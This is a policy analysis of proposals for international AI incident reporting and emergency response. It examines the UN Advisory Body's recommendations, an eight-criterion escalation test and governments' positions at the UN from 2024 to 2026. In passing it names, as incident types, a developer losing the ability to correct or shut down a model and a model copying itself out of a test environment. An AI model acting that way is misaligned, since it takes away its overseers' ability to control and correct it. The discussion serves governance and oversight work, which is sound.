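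They also suggested that governments could press reluctant states to take part by refusing AI imports from countries that the Governance Organization had not certified, much as they can refuse flights from countries without ICAO certification. The same pressure could support incident reporting if the largest markets applied it. However, they conceded that international standard-setting is slow and that a small group of leading AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first. This concession weakens the case for starting at the UN.

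### When an incident should go international

The workshop's complaint about definitions has lost some of its force. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* now offers governments 29 criteria for describing an incident in a common format. An emergency body would also have to decide whether an incident requires other countries to act, and Gomez and colleagues designed a test for that. It ends in one of three results: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" if neither applies. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

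1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure are the assessors?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that make it work? Has a developer lost the ability to correct or shut down a system? Any yes means "escalate".
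4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it done a recognised type of harm, and does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread, take international coordination? If so, escalate.
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
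8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness others may share? If so, alert.

The third criterion works like the WHO's short list of diseases that countries must always report. Reporting doesn't have to wait until someone is harmed, which matters because a company that discovers a theft of model weights will rarely see what the thief does with them. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it has led to harm.

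They tested the criteria on ten incidents, including the sexualised deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok. At the peak, thousands of unconnected users produced about 6,700 images an hour without the consent of the people shown, some of whom were minors. AI clearly caused the harm, no exclusion applied, and nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it, so the incident was neither ruled out nor escalated under the first three criteria. A single image might rate only level 2 or 3, and an assessor who judged the images one by one would miss the scale of the problem. But the images all came from the same model, and incidents with a shared technical cause form a cluster if they occur within about 30 days of each other. Judging the images as a cluster, they rated it level 4 or 5 and escalated it.

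That judgement is open to question. The paper reports elsewhere that the deepfakes scored no higher than level 3 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, which have no good measure for distress or loss of dignity. Criterion 6 would probably have escalated the case anyway, because its first question is whether confirmed harm has occurred in two or more countries. But that question sets no minimum severity. Taken literally, it would require international coordination over a chatbot error that cost one person in France and another in Brazil a few euros. An emergency body that used this rule would have more cases than it could handle, so the criterion needs a minimum level of harm.

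The fifth criterion also appears in two versions. In the flow chart, severe harm is enough for escalation, while in the summary the harm must also be spreading across borders. A government would want to know which version applies before it agreed to report a disaster at home.

For irreversible harm, assessors estimate *D*, the share of the original state that nobody can recover, from 0 (all of it is recoverable) to 1 (none of it is). They estimate *D* separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and restoring society, including public trust. At first they use the highest value that the early reports allow, because an underrated incident may become impossible to contain by the time they correct the rating. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for control and for both kinds of restoration, which depend on it.

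Of the ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three, including the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, even though the interim report had named autonomous weapons among the dangers Function 6 was meant to address. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, so their test is better evidence of where the rules fail than of how well they work.

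The criteria also strengthen the case for some kind of central body. A company can tell whether two failures came from its own model, but not whether its competitors' models are failing in the same way. Gomez and colleagues concluded that, in practice, only a coordinating body with data from many companies could make that comparison. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. A body that relied on company reports alone would have missed these. The Future Society, a think tank that collaborated on the criteria, has since published its own case for cross-border incident infrastructure, arguing that incidents are growing quickly while global coordination lags behind.

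### Who could switch a model off

Even with a clear trigger, an emergency response needs someone with the authority to act. No international organisation can order a company to shut down a model, and one government's orders may have no effect on a model that runs in another country. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies mainly to systems that are on the EU market or affect people in the EU, and Gomez and colleagues note that this leaves gaps when a system runs elsewhere.

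A global body could still be useful without the power to give such orders. The government of the country where the model runs could order the company to stop running it, and other governments could bar it from their markets. The global body would confirm what had happened, ask the host government to act and tell the other governments what to block. Apollo Research's proposal for withdrawing harmful systems makes most sense in this form. Relatively few host governments would need to cooperate because, as Ho and colleagues observed, a few countries dominate cloud computing.

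Relying on the host government is a weak point because it may want to protect a leading national company or may be using the model itself. Once people have downloaded a model, the best response is to warn likely targets and fix the weaknesses the model exploits, which requires good information more than legal authority.

### The argument from lead time

If governments start building an emergency body only once they accept that a danger is serious, they must be able to finish it before that danger causes great harm. On the interim report's estimate, they would need more than three years' warning, which is a long time in AI. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the leading models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They thought that several of the challenges from advanced AI might require international action before the risks materialised, and the Advisory Body also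 warned about waiting in its final report.

However, *T* is not fixed, since frightened governments can move quickly, as they did after Chernobyl. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) examines how an AI crisis could produce similar momentum. Chatham House, the research institute that published the paper, describes cooperation as apparently near impossible at present because of geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies. If so, pushing for a full emergency body before a crisis may get nowhere. But the paper also includes a chapter of recommendations on preparing for a crisis. Preparation matters because a crisis can create political will without providing trained staff or reliable data.

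Starting early also risks preparing for the wrong danger. A body that governments designed in 2024 might have suited chatbots better than the autonomous agents that followed. The argument that such a body takes time to set up would also justify a standing organisation for any conceivable disaster, so its supporters still have to show that an AI emergency is likely or grave enough to be worth the cost.

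The case for a global body is more persuasive for the groundwork than for the whole institution. Gomez and colleagues found that triggers fail unless governments and companies have already agreed on definitions and severity scales and someone collects the necessary data. This work is slow but fairly cheap, and most of it would be useful whatever form the danger took. Governments could begin it before agreeing on what powers an emergency body should have.

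## The case for a small office and a scientific panel first

In its final report, the Advisory Body recommended starting with institutions to study AI, discuss it and help poorer countries use it, and leaving any body with real powers for later. Its press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), described the proposals as "light institutional mechanisms". The Advisory Body's case for this order is fairly good for rules and inspections, but much weaker for emergency response, which it dropped from the recommendations altogether.

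The members made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year
3. an AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps
4. a capacity development network, linking centres that offer training, computing power and data
5. a global fund for AI, for countries that cannot get these things otherwise
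6. a global AI data framework, with common principles for the data that developers use to train models
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The network, the fund and the data framework are mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI. The standards exchange is distantly linked to Function 6, because the UN AI Advisory Body thought that formal safety standards might one day give an agency something to verify. Any responsibility for monitoring, incidents and emergencies falls to the panel, the dialogue and the office.

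### A panel that reports on new risks

The panel would have 30 to 50 experts from different disciplines, serving as volunteers and in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. Governments could nominate experts, and experts could also nominate themselves. The panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and a quarterly digest on ways AI could serve the UN's development goals. It would also write ad hoc reports on emerging issues, particularly new risks and gaps in governance.

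The ad hoc reports matter most for Function 6, because a new danger cannot wait months for the next survey. The UN AI Advisory Body did not settle who could request one or how quickly the panel should produce it. A steering committee would set the research agenda, and the full panel might meet in person twice a year. Under this arrangement, a few members could write an urgent warning within a week, but they would not be required to.

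The panel would mostly gather and explain existing research. This suits risks that build up slowly in public view, such as job losses. When a danger is sudden, the important facts may be inside a company. The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report suggested assessments every six months and "arrangements with companies on access to information". The panel's mandate in the final report includes an annual survey but no such arrangements, although the Advisory Body still hoped that companies would share more with outside researchers. Without that access, the panel could tell governments what published research implies about a risk, but it would rarely be the first to know that something had gone wrong.

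There was still good reason to want a UN panel even though other expert groups were already assessing AI. The Advisory Body looked at seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries, all rich, belonged to every one, while 118 countries belonged to none. A government with no AI institute of its own and no part in these initiatives would gain something from an independent warning, even if better-connected governments had heard it earlier.

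### Incidents at a twice-yearly meeting

The dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society groups together alongside existing UN meetings. Of its two sessions a year, one might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. One of its four purposes would be the voluntary sharing of significant AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of state agencies to respond.

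This criterion partly answers the Royal Society workshop's question about what counts as an AI incident. It would exclude thousands of minor failures that don't need international discussion. But it depends on the responder's capacity rather than on the event itself. A cyberattack that Germany's specialists could contain quickly might overwhelm a small island state, and only the island's case would qualify, even if the attackers used the same AI tool in both.

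The threshold also leaves out near misses. If a company finds that a model has copied itself out of a test environment and shuts it down, no state agency comes under strain, but other governments would badly want to know. A government that does report must also admit to 192 others that its own agencies could not cope, which gives it a reason not to report.

A twice-yearly meeting can help governments learn from past incidents, but it cannot warn them about one that is still going on. An incident that happened the day after one session might not be shared until the next, six months later. The UN AI Advisory Body compared incident sharing at the dialogue to the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and the WHO's on disease surveillance, but the WHO's members must notify it within 24 hours of assessing an event.

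It is also unclear when the sharing would start. The recommendation includes it among the dialogue's purposes from the outset. In a later passage, on a possible agency, the members wrote that the dialogue could become a suitable forum for it "over time", and referred to the capacities of "existing agencies", which could include UN agencies. Perhaps different people drafted the two passages.

Two smaller ideas might have done more for Function 6 in the long run. The members suggested workshops on thresholds for tracking and reporting AI incidents. An emergency system needs this kind of definitional work first. They also expected regular meetings to build relationships and "communication lines for times of crisis". This is the closest the recommendations come to preparing for an emergency, but the lines are only a hoped-for side effect of the meetings, and no one would be responsible for keeping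 them open.

### What the AI office would do

The office would report to the Secretary-General, advise him on AI and act as the "glue" between the other proposed bodies. It would also keep in touch with companies, academics and civil society. Some of its staff would be seconded from other parts of the UN, including ITU, UNESCO, the human rights office, the development programme and UNCTAD, the trade and development body.

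Secondment is a quick and cheap way to start, and it gives a new office allies in the agencies it has to coordinate. It also determines what the office is good at. Staff from these bodies would know a lot about telecommunications, education, trade and human rights. For an emergency, the office would also need people who had run a cyber incident team or tested advanced models, and the members did not mention any such people. They wanted the office to focus on civilian uses of AI, so autonomous weapons, which they had listed among the dangers under Function 6, would largely fall outside its work.

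The UN AI Advisory Body set out possible work for the first year:

- recruit the scientific panel and support it
- run the policy dialogue, starting with risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different countries
- help ITU and other standards bodies set up the standards exchange
- design the capacity network and the fund, with money for the first projects within six months of the fund's creation
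- publish an annual list of investment priorities
- draw up a classification of risks, a review of AI policies worldwide and a map of the organisations involved
- report to member states every quarter and offer training to their representatives
- set up a steering committee with ITU, UNCTAD, UNESCO and others to review progress every three months

This is a lot for a small office, but it includes no incident database, list of emergency contacts or crisis exercise. It also includes no procedure for responding when a government reports an emergency, such as an AI-driven attack that has shut down its hospitals. The most relevant item is the work on risk thresholds, because agreeing on which risks are intolerable is a first step towards governments deciding when to act together. The members wrote that an office should be in place to "respond to unforeseen developments", but the same sentence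 is about adjusting governance frameworks, so they probably meant revising policy, not handling a crisis.

### Where Function 6 went

The final report reprints the interim report's chart of the seven functions, including the label that leaves out emergency response. Emergency response reappears near the end, among the tasks that a future agency might perform.

| Part of Function 6 | Kept | Voluntary version | Left to a possible agency |
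|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor risks | The panel's annual surveys and ad hoc reports | None | Monitoring AI systems that could threaten peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law |
| Report incidents | No duty to report | Sharing significant incidents at the dialogue | Receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse, and reporting on serious breaches |
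| Coordinate emergency response | Nothing | Nothing | Coordinating emergency responses, accountability and remedies for harm |
| Maintain a shared emergency capacity and "off-switches" | Nothing | Nothing | Not listed |

The members kept only the monitoring part of an agency's possible work, and they changed how it would be done. The panel would monitor the whole field of AI, mostly through published research, whereas an agency would monitor particular systems. An agency could also have set safety standards, verified that states kept their obligations and promoted peaceful uses of AI.

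The members wrote that the world needed common ground on governance partly to detect and respond to incidents that cross jurisdictions. But they classed emergency response with enforcement and verification, as one of the "harder" functions that would take more money and authority than they were proposing. This grouping is a mistake, because verification means checking up on a government or company that may not want it, while in many emergencies the government concerned will be asking for help.

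### Why the members held back

The members had heard in consultations that the case for an agency had not been made and that governments had little appetite for one. They also gave practical reasons for starting with a small office. They limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and pointed to the difficulty of building international institutions on a large scale. One office serving all the new bodies would also cost less to run than a separate organisation supporting each.

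The UN AI Advisory Body reported that feedback on its interim report "largely confirmed" that the world needed the seven functions. Some respondents asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". On the harder functions, however, the feedback was that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, and that there was not yet a case for giving these functions to an institution. The body did not publish how many respondents held each view.

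The point about treaties is sound for enforcement, because an inspector needs a rule to check against, and in 2024 there was no global rule on how to build or test an advanced model. But the feedback, as the members summarised it, applied the same condition to reporting and emergency response. Governments can report incidents without a treaty, and the members recommended that they do so. Governments can also agree to keep a contact available at all hours, or to send experts when another country asks for them. The treaty argument counts against an agency with inspectors, but not against these simpler arrangements.

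The claim that nobody had made the case for an agency is also odd coming from this group. Its terms of reference invited it to work out the functions, form and timetable of one, and it had consulted hundreds of experts. The members could have set out the best version of the case and explained where it failed, but they reported the absence of a case as a finding. They may well have been right, since supporters had not agreed on what an agency would inspect or which rules it would enforce. But the members had invoked the precautionary principle in their interim report, and by the final report they had shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted to act.

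Cost also cannot fully explain why the members proposed a global fund but not an agency. They roughly estimated that building AI capacity in countries that lacked it would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies, and proposed the fund to help meet that need. They gave no comparable figure for an agency when they explained why they did not recommend one. A more likely reason is that an agency with powers would make demands of governments, most of which stood to gain something from a fund.

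The case for starting with the panel depends heavily on the one-year limit. The interim report estimated that horizon scanning could start within a year, while a shared emergency capacity would take more than three. Choosing by what is achievable in a year therefore favours the panel and rules out the emergency capacity, however important each is. That is a reasonable way to decide what to finish first, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to start.

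A better defence of the members' choice is that it protected the proposals that governments would accept. If they had tied the panel to a contested agency, they might have lost both. A panel and a dialogue could also make a later agency easier to design, by giving governments a shared account of the risks and some practice in discussing them. An office in the Secretariat can take on more work as the need grows, without a new treaty each time.

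The Advisory Body's members wrote that they had hesitated between what was feasible and what was ambitious and decided to do both, but they did neither on emergencies.

### The limits of the nuclear, aviation and finance models

GPD and ECNL had complained that the members did not evaluate the institutions they used as models. The members partly addressed this in the final report, but they still did not ask how well those institutions would protect human rights.

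The UN AI Advisory Body began with the IAEA, which rests on a bargain in which states get help with nuclear energy, agriculture and medicine in return for guarantees that they will not make weapons. The bargain is enforceable because nuclear technology depends on particular materials, states control much of the supply, and weapons programmes are expensive and hard to hide. The body thought AI differed on each count, because the term covers many techniques with countless uses, companies hold much of the most powerful technology, and AI-based weapons would probably be inexpensive and easy to hide.

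In a footnote, however, the members observed that the most advanced systems were becoming more expensive even as the price of any given system fell, and that these were arguably the most important to control. The nuclear comparison fits these systems better than the main text suggests, at least until cheaper models match them.

Civil aviation and shipping have mature technologies, a fairly clear line between civilian and military use, and established national regulators who apply the international standards. AI had none of these in 2024. Like Ho and colleagues, the members thought the market pressure that makes countries follow ICAO's standards was a useful model for AI.

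They also admired two financial bodies that work without a treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members review one another's performance, and a bad review damages a country's reputation. The G20 created the other body, the Financial Stability Board, in 2009. Governments gave both bodies monitoring work without treaty obligations, which undercuts the feedback that such obligations must come before monitoring institutions.

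AI differs from uranium and aircraft mostly in how the technology can be controlled, which is a good reason to doubt that inspectors could keep track of every dangerous model. These differences matter much less for incident reporting and emergency help, where the organisation would pass on what a government or company already knows rather than search for hidden activity. The members drew a similar lesson from the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board, that severe risks with widespread impact often call for global coordination. They then postponed a new institution until the risks of AI became "clearer and more pronounced", which would make it difficult for the institution to help states stay ahead of those risks, as they hoped it would.

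### What existing UN agencies offered

Without a new agency, the UN's existing ones would have to do more. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) gives the fullest account of what they thought they could contribute. A working group of more than 40 UN entities prepared it, partly for the Advisory Body. The group sent a survey to 57 entities, received 44 replies and interviewed ten of the respondents.

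The working group recommended building on what the UN already did, and it had some relevant experience to offer:

- ITU helps countries set up national computer incident response teams and runs cyber drills with them.
- The UN refugee agency regularly raises emergency funds and moves staff and supplies at short notice.
- ITU has a fast-track procedure that can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks.
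- The IAEA can report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council, which has powers of enforcement.

The group presented the refugee agency's experience and ITU's fast track as lessons for extreme AI incidents, such as a large AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. Neither agency offered to take charge of such an incident. The incident response teams come closest to what Function 6 requires, but they are national bodies that deal with computer security, and it is unclear whether they would be responsible for a model that gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone make a pathogen.

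The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination reported that people harmed by AI had no internationally coordinated route to redress, apart from voluntary efforts to monitor AI incidents. It called for further deliberation on whether the UN could play a role in addressing existential risks from AI or complex AI-driven attacks on states, both of which are among the main concerns of Function 6.

When asked which AI risks the UN should address, most of the agencies named biased data, discrimination and the digital divide, followed by misinformation, hasty deployment and cybersecurity. Nearly all wanted the UN to concentrate on training public officials. These answers are sensible for organisations that work mainly on development and rights, but they do not suggest that the existing system was about to produce an emergency service.

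The agencies described their own abilities, and the working group did not try to judge how well their rules and programmes worked. The agencies also had an interest in showing that the UN did not need a new body to compete with them. This makes it more significant that none of them mentioned emergencies, because any agency ready to coordinate the response to a major AI incident had good reason to say so in the survey.

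UN agencies' need for AI staff is a further problem for the proposed AI office. The working group urged UN bodies to build their own AI expertise and conceded that they would have to compete with industry for staff. An office that borrows its staff from these agencies can usefully connect their specialists in health, telecommunications and human rights, but it cannot coordinate expertise that none of the agencies has.

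### When governments should think again

The members did not rule out an agency for good. They thought governments might need to consider one, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated". They suggested three possible signs:

- the prospect of someone developing AI systems that people could not control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, a company or a state
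- indications of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans, which the members said was not present in the systems of 2024

They added that some global mechanism might eventually become essential if governments wanted to enforce red lines. It could include pooled resources for AI research, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, so that countries accepting limits would also share the benefits.

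These conditions are hard to apply. The members did not explain what "concentrated" meant, and it could refer to a few companies, a few models or a few kinds of catastrophe. People who already feared uncontrollable systems in 2024 would readily see a "prospect" of them, while sceptics may never accept that there is one. The members named nobody to judge whether the conditions had been met. They left any decision to begin a formal process to member states, so even an undisputed sign would not trigger anything by itself.

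All three signs also concern the nature of AI systems rather than the harm they do. If criminals used an ordinary, traceable model to disable the power grids of several countries, the attack would meet none of the three conditions, even though governments would want a coordinated response. The list was only a set of examples, but a threshold based on the number or severity of incidents would have been an obvious addition, especially since participants in the dialogue were supposed to hear about them.

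The members cited chemical weapons as a precedent for moving gradually from light rules to strong ones. States restricted them in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but did not agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993, 94 years after the first restrictions. In the meantime, armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The members' other, more encouraging example was the 1975 limits on gene-splicing research, which tied the level of containment to the estimated risk and in effect prohibited some experiments before any disaster had occurred.

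### Whether watching is enough

The members acknowledged that waiting was dangerous because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, so a response that begins only once a threat has emerged may come too late. They proposed a "watching brief", under which distinguished experts would monitor emerging developments and the panel would commission research on whether the world needed an agency. They expected continued scientific assessment, together with the policy dialogue, to ensure that the world "is not surprised".

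They had not worked this out in much detail. The research was to appear in the panel's quarterly digests, but under its mandate these deal with AI's uses for development. The ad hoc reports on new risks would have suited it better.

The larger difficulty is that governments can see a danger coming and still have nothing ready. After the panel issues a warning, they have to discuss it, decide what to do, negotiate terms, find money and recruit people. Monitoring speeds up only the warning. Even if the panel foresaw a dangerous capability two years ahead, governments that started building an emergency capacity the same day would still be at least a year late by the interim report's estimate. Waiting for the next session of the dialogue could add another six months.

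AI was likely to keep changing in the meantime. In a survey for the Advisory Body in May 2024, about 89% of 348 experts expected AI adoption to accelerate over the following 18 months.

A warning from a respected panel might frighten governments into acting quickly, as Chernobyl did. Evidence the panel had gathered over several years might also keep governments from building the wrong institution in a panic. Experts can sometimes persuade people to accept limits before anything terrible happens, as they did with gene splicing. But a panel can only be the start of a response, and the members recommend very little of the rest.

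UN humanitarian agencies try to act before a famine or flood, and they have learned that this takes shared forecasts, agreed triggers, a clear role for everyone involved and money that is available in advance. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination drew on their experience in its white paper. The watching brief would supply forecasts and a rough sketch of some triggers, but not roles or money.

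The missing parts could have been simple. Governments could have agreed that certain events, such as a developer losing control of an advanced model, would prompt an ad hoc report within days and an emergency session of the dialogue soon after. Each government could have named an official to contact in an emergency, and the AI office could have kept the list of contacts and tested it once a year. These arrangements would have required no inspectors or treaty, and a small office could have set them up within a year. The members' reasons for not recommending an agency do not explain why they left these arrangements out.

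## Why governments disagreed about the UN's role

The Advisory Body had not recommended simple emergency arrangements, such as a list of contacts, and very few governments asked for them. At the UN between 2024 and 2026, governments argued mostly about who should have a say over AI and who should have access to it, and both rich and poor countries were wary of creating new organisations.

### Early caution about new bodies

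On 5 April 2024, diplomats in New York gave their first reactions to a draft of the Global Digital Compact, which already proposed scientific assessments of AI, a global dialogue and a fund. The Biden administration's delegate wanted to strengthen existing organisations and avoid duplicating their work, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). The delegate added that any recommendation for the UN to govern AI should rest on rigorous analysis and fit the mandates of UN bodies.

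The Biden administration supported using the UN to agree on broad principles. Two weeks earlier, it had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 other states backed and the Assembly adopted without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries that often negotiates alongside China. The G77 wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, but because of the cost and the UN's shortage of cash, it would consider new bodies only if they filled a gap or clearly helped existing ones. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, asked delegates to keep the wording on AI flexible while the Advisory Body finished its report.

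None of these speakers mentioned AI incidents or emergencies. Their caution supports the Advisory Body's remark that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It is weaker evidence of how states viewed cheap emergency arrangements, because the diplomats who presented the draft had not described any.

### Who sponsored resolution 79/325

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The United States, which had led a separate resolution in March 2024, did not sponsor this one. The Assembly's president submitted the draft, according to the UN library's record of *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). In November 2024 he had asked Spain and Costa Rica to lead the negotiations, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*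 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote, which means that no state insisted on one, though some may still have disliked the text. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The American delegation could have done the same with the AI resolution and presumably chose not to.

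Iraq, speaking for the G77, said the bloc had been flexible but had not given up its demand for help building capacity. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the agreement showed that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology. Neither mentioned incidents or emergencies, at least in the UN's summary.

The negotiators had disagreed over who would influence the Panel. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and play a larger role in nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Negotiators widely agreed on protecting the Panel from large technology companies.

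Governments also wanted to limit the involvement of UN staff, partly because UN bodies were competing for mandates and money. They were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which grew out of the technology envoy's office, serve as the Panel's secretariat. They turned instead to a working group of several UN bodies.

This distrust is a problem for Function 6 because the Advisory Body had wanted a small office in the Secretariat to coordinate the new bodies. Governments that hesitated to let ODET handle the Panel's administration would probably hesitate even more to send it confidential reports about AI failures.

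### The American objection

The Trump administration took a much harder line than Biden's. In September 2025, a month after the resolution, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate on AI that the US rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, Axios (2025) reported. He argued this more fully the following February in a New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and criticised the Global Dialogue by name for its "atmosphere of fear".

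Kratsios argued that AI governance should be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He warned that centralised control in the name of safety could make tyranny more likely, and that policies aimed at speculative risks would protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thought had gone unrealised for decades. He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses, and offered to help other countries buy American systems that they could run within their own borders.

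This is a serious argument against a global regulator. A body that licensed models worldwide could well delay useful products, and the largest companies would handle its paperwork most easily. The argument is much weaker against incident reporting. Under the nuclear notification convention, states tell one another about accidents without giving the IAEA control over their reactors. A country that uses American models in its hospitals would also want to know quickly if one of those models had failed elsewhere. In New Delhi, Kratsios did not mention incident reporting or emergencies, so it is unclear whether he would object to a voluntary scheme.

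Governments disagree partly about how likely an AI catastrophe is. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at the UN. A government that doubts an AI catastrophe is likely will see little point in an international body to manage one. Axios concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters.

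The administration was, however, starting to build some of the same functions at home. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The order also told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse to work with companies on finding and fixing software weaknesses. Later that month, leaders of the G7, to which the United States belongs, discussed incident sharing at their summit in France. Washington therefore seems to object less to monitoring and warnings than to letting a universal body run them.

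### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Assembly held a recorded vote only because the United States asked for one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. According to a report in Newsday, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

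Several delegations explained their positions:

- The United States called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.
- Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.
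- Uruguay, for the G77, regretted that there had been a vote and repeated the bloc's call for a fair role for developing countries.
- The EU, speaking also for Australia, Canada, South Korea and others, asked the members to protect the Panel's independence.
- The United Kingdom asked them to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.
- China wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

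The UN's summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia, and nobody in it mentions incidents or emergencies.

The American list of proper UN work is more compatible with Function 6 than the vote suggests. The interim report described Function 6 as a response to threats to international stability, which is close to the UN's role in peace and security. An arrangement for dealing with AI-driven attacks on power grids would arguably fit the list better than a panel that also studies AI in schools and farming, though the American delegate did not draw that conclusion.

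The 117 governments that voted yes agreed only to let 40 experts assess existing research. The vote didn't require anyone to disclose anything or accept a duty to help in a crisis, so it isn't evidence that those governments supported a stronger body.

The single American vote matters far more for incident reporting than it did for the appointments. A Costa Rican co-chair said in *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. A reporting scheme without American companies would miss more than half of these models.

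### The argument about duplication

The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea all supported the Panel, but several of them already did related work elsewhere. They had practical reasons for caution. The same few specialists would have to staff every new process, and companies might have to report the same facts in several formats.

Japan argued for building on existing frameworks. At the July session, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, suggested two, the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The Hiroshima process has a voluntary code under which developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Japan and its Southeast Asian partners had compared the Hiroshima framework with the region's own and found many more similarities than gaps. Iida did not mention incident reports or emergencies in these remarks.

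Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys, who had tried to use AI to match different countries' rules, raised a technical objection. He said transparency under an international standard might mean that a company can explain how its model works, while under the EU's AI Act it might mean keeping system logs as evidence. Incident reports would present the same difficulty. Two countries could both require companies to report "serious" failures but define "serious" differently, so their reports could not be compared.

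The session's co-chair from Costa Rica wanted governments to make progress on shared terms, comparable risk ratings and "interoperable incident reporting" before the 2027 Dialogue. Her proposal would avoid both a new agency and a single set of rules. Each country could keep its own system as long as others could read its reports. This was the most specific suggestion about Function 6 from any government in these UN debates, though it would only make reports easier to share and would not organise a response.

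At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, the United Kingdom's delegate asked the Panel's two co-chairs how the Panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report, an existing scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks. Maria Ressa, a journalist and one of the co-chairs, replied that her fellow co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had chaired that review, and that the Panel had relied on it and cited it (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

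The work therefore does overlap, but this may do little harm. A government outside the G7 is more likely to trust findings from a panel that includes experts from its own region, even if the panel draws on the same studies as another group. The drawback is that 40 busy people spend months agreeing on conclusions that the other group has already reached.

Duplication is a much weaker objection to a global emergency service. In these debates, none of the countries that worried about overlap named an existing body that warned every government about AI incidents or coordinated help. Canada mentioned the international network of AI institutes, which could connect specialists in a crisis, but only for its member countries.

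The EU came closest to acknowledging the gap. At the June briefing, its delegate noted that AI was changing faster than annual reports could follow and asked what "interim advisories or rapid response assessments" the Panel planned. The EU also wanted short briefs on cybersecurity and on the malicious use of AI by non-state groups. Ressa said that the Panel had discussed briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and financial markets. Bengio said that strong evidence would always arrive some time after the technology, so governments would sometimes have to act without it. Neither Ressa nor Bengio described a procedure for issuing an urgent warning.

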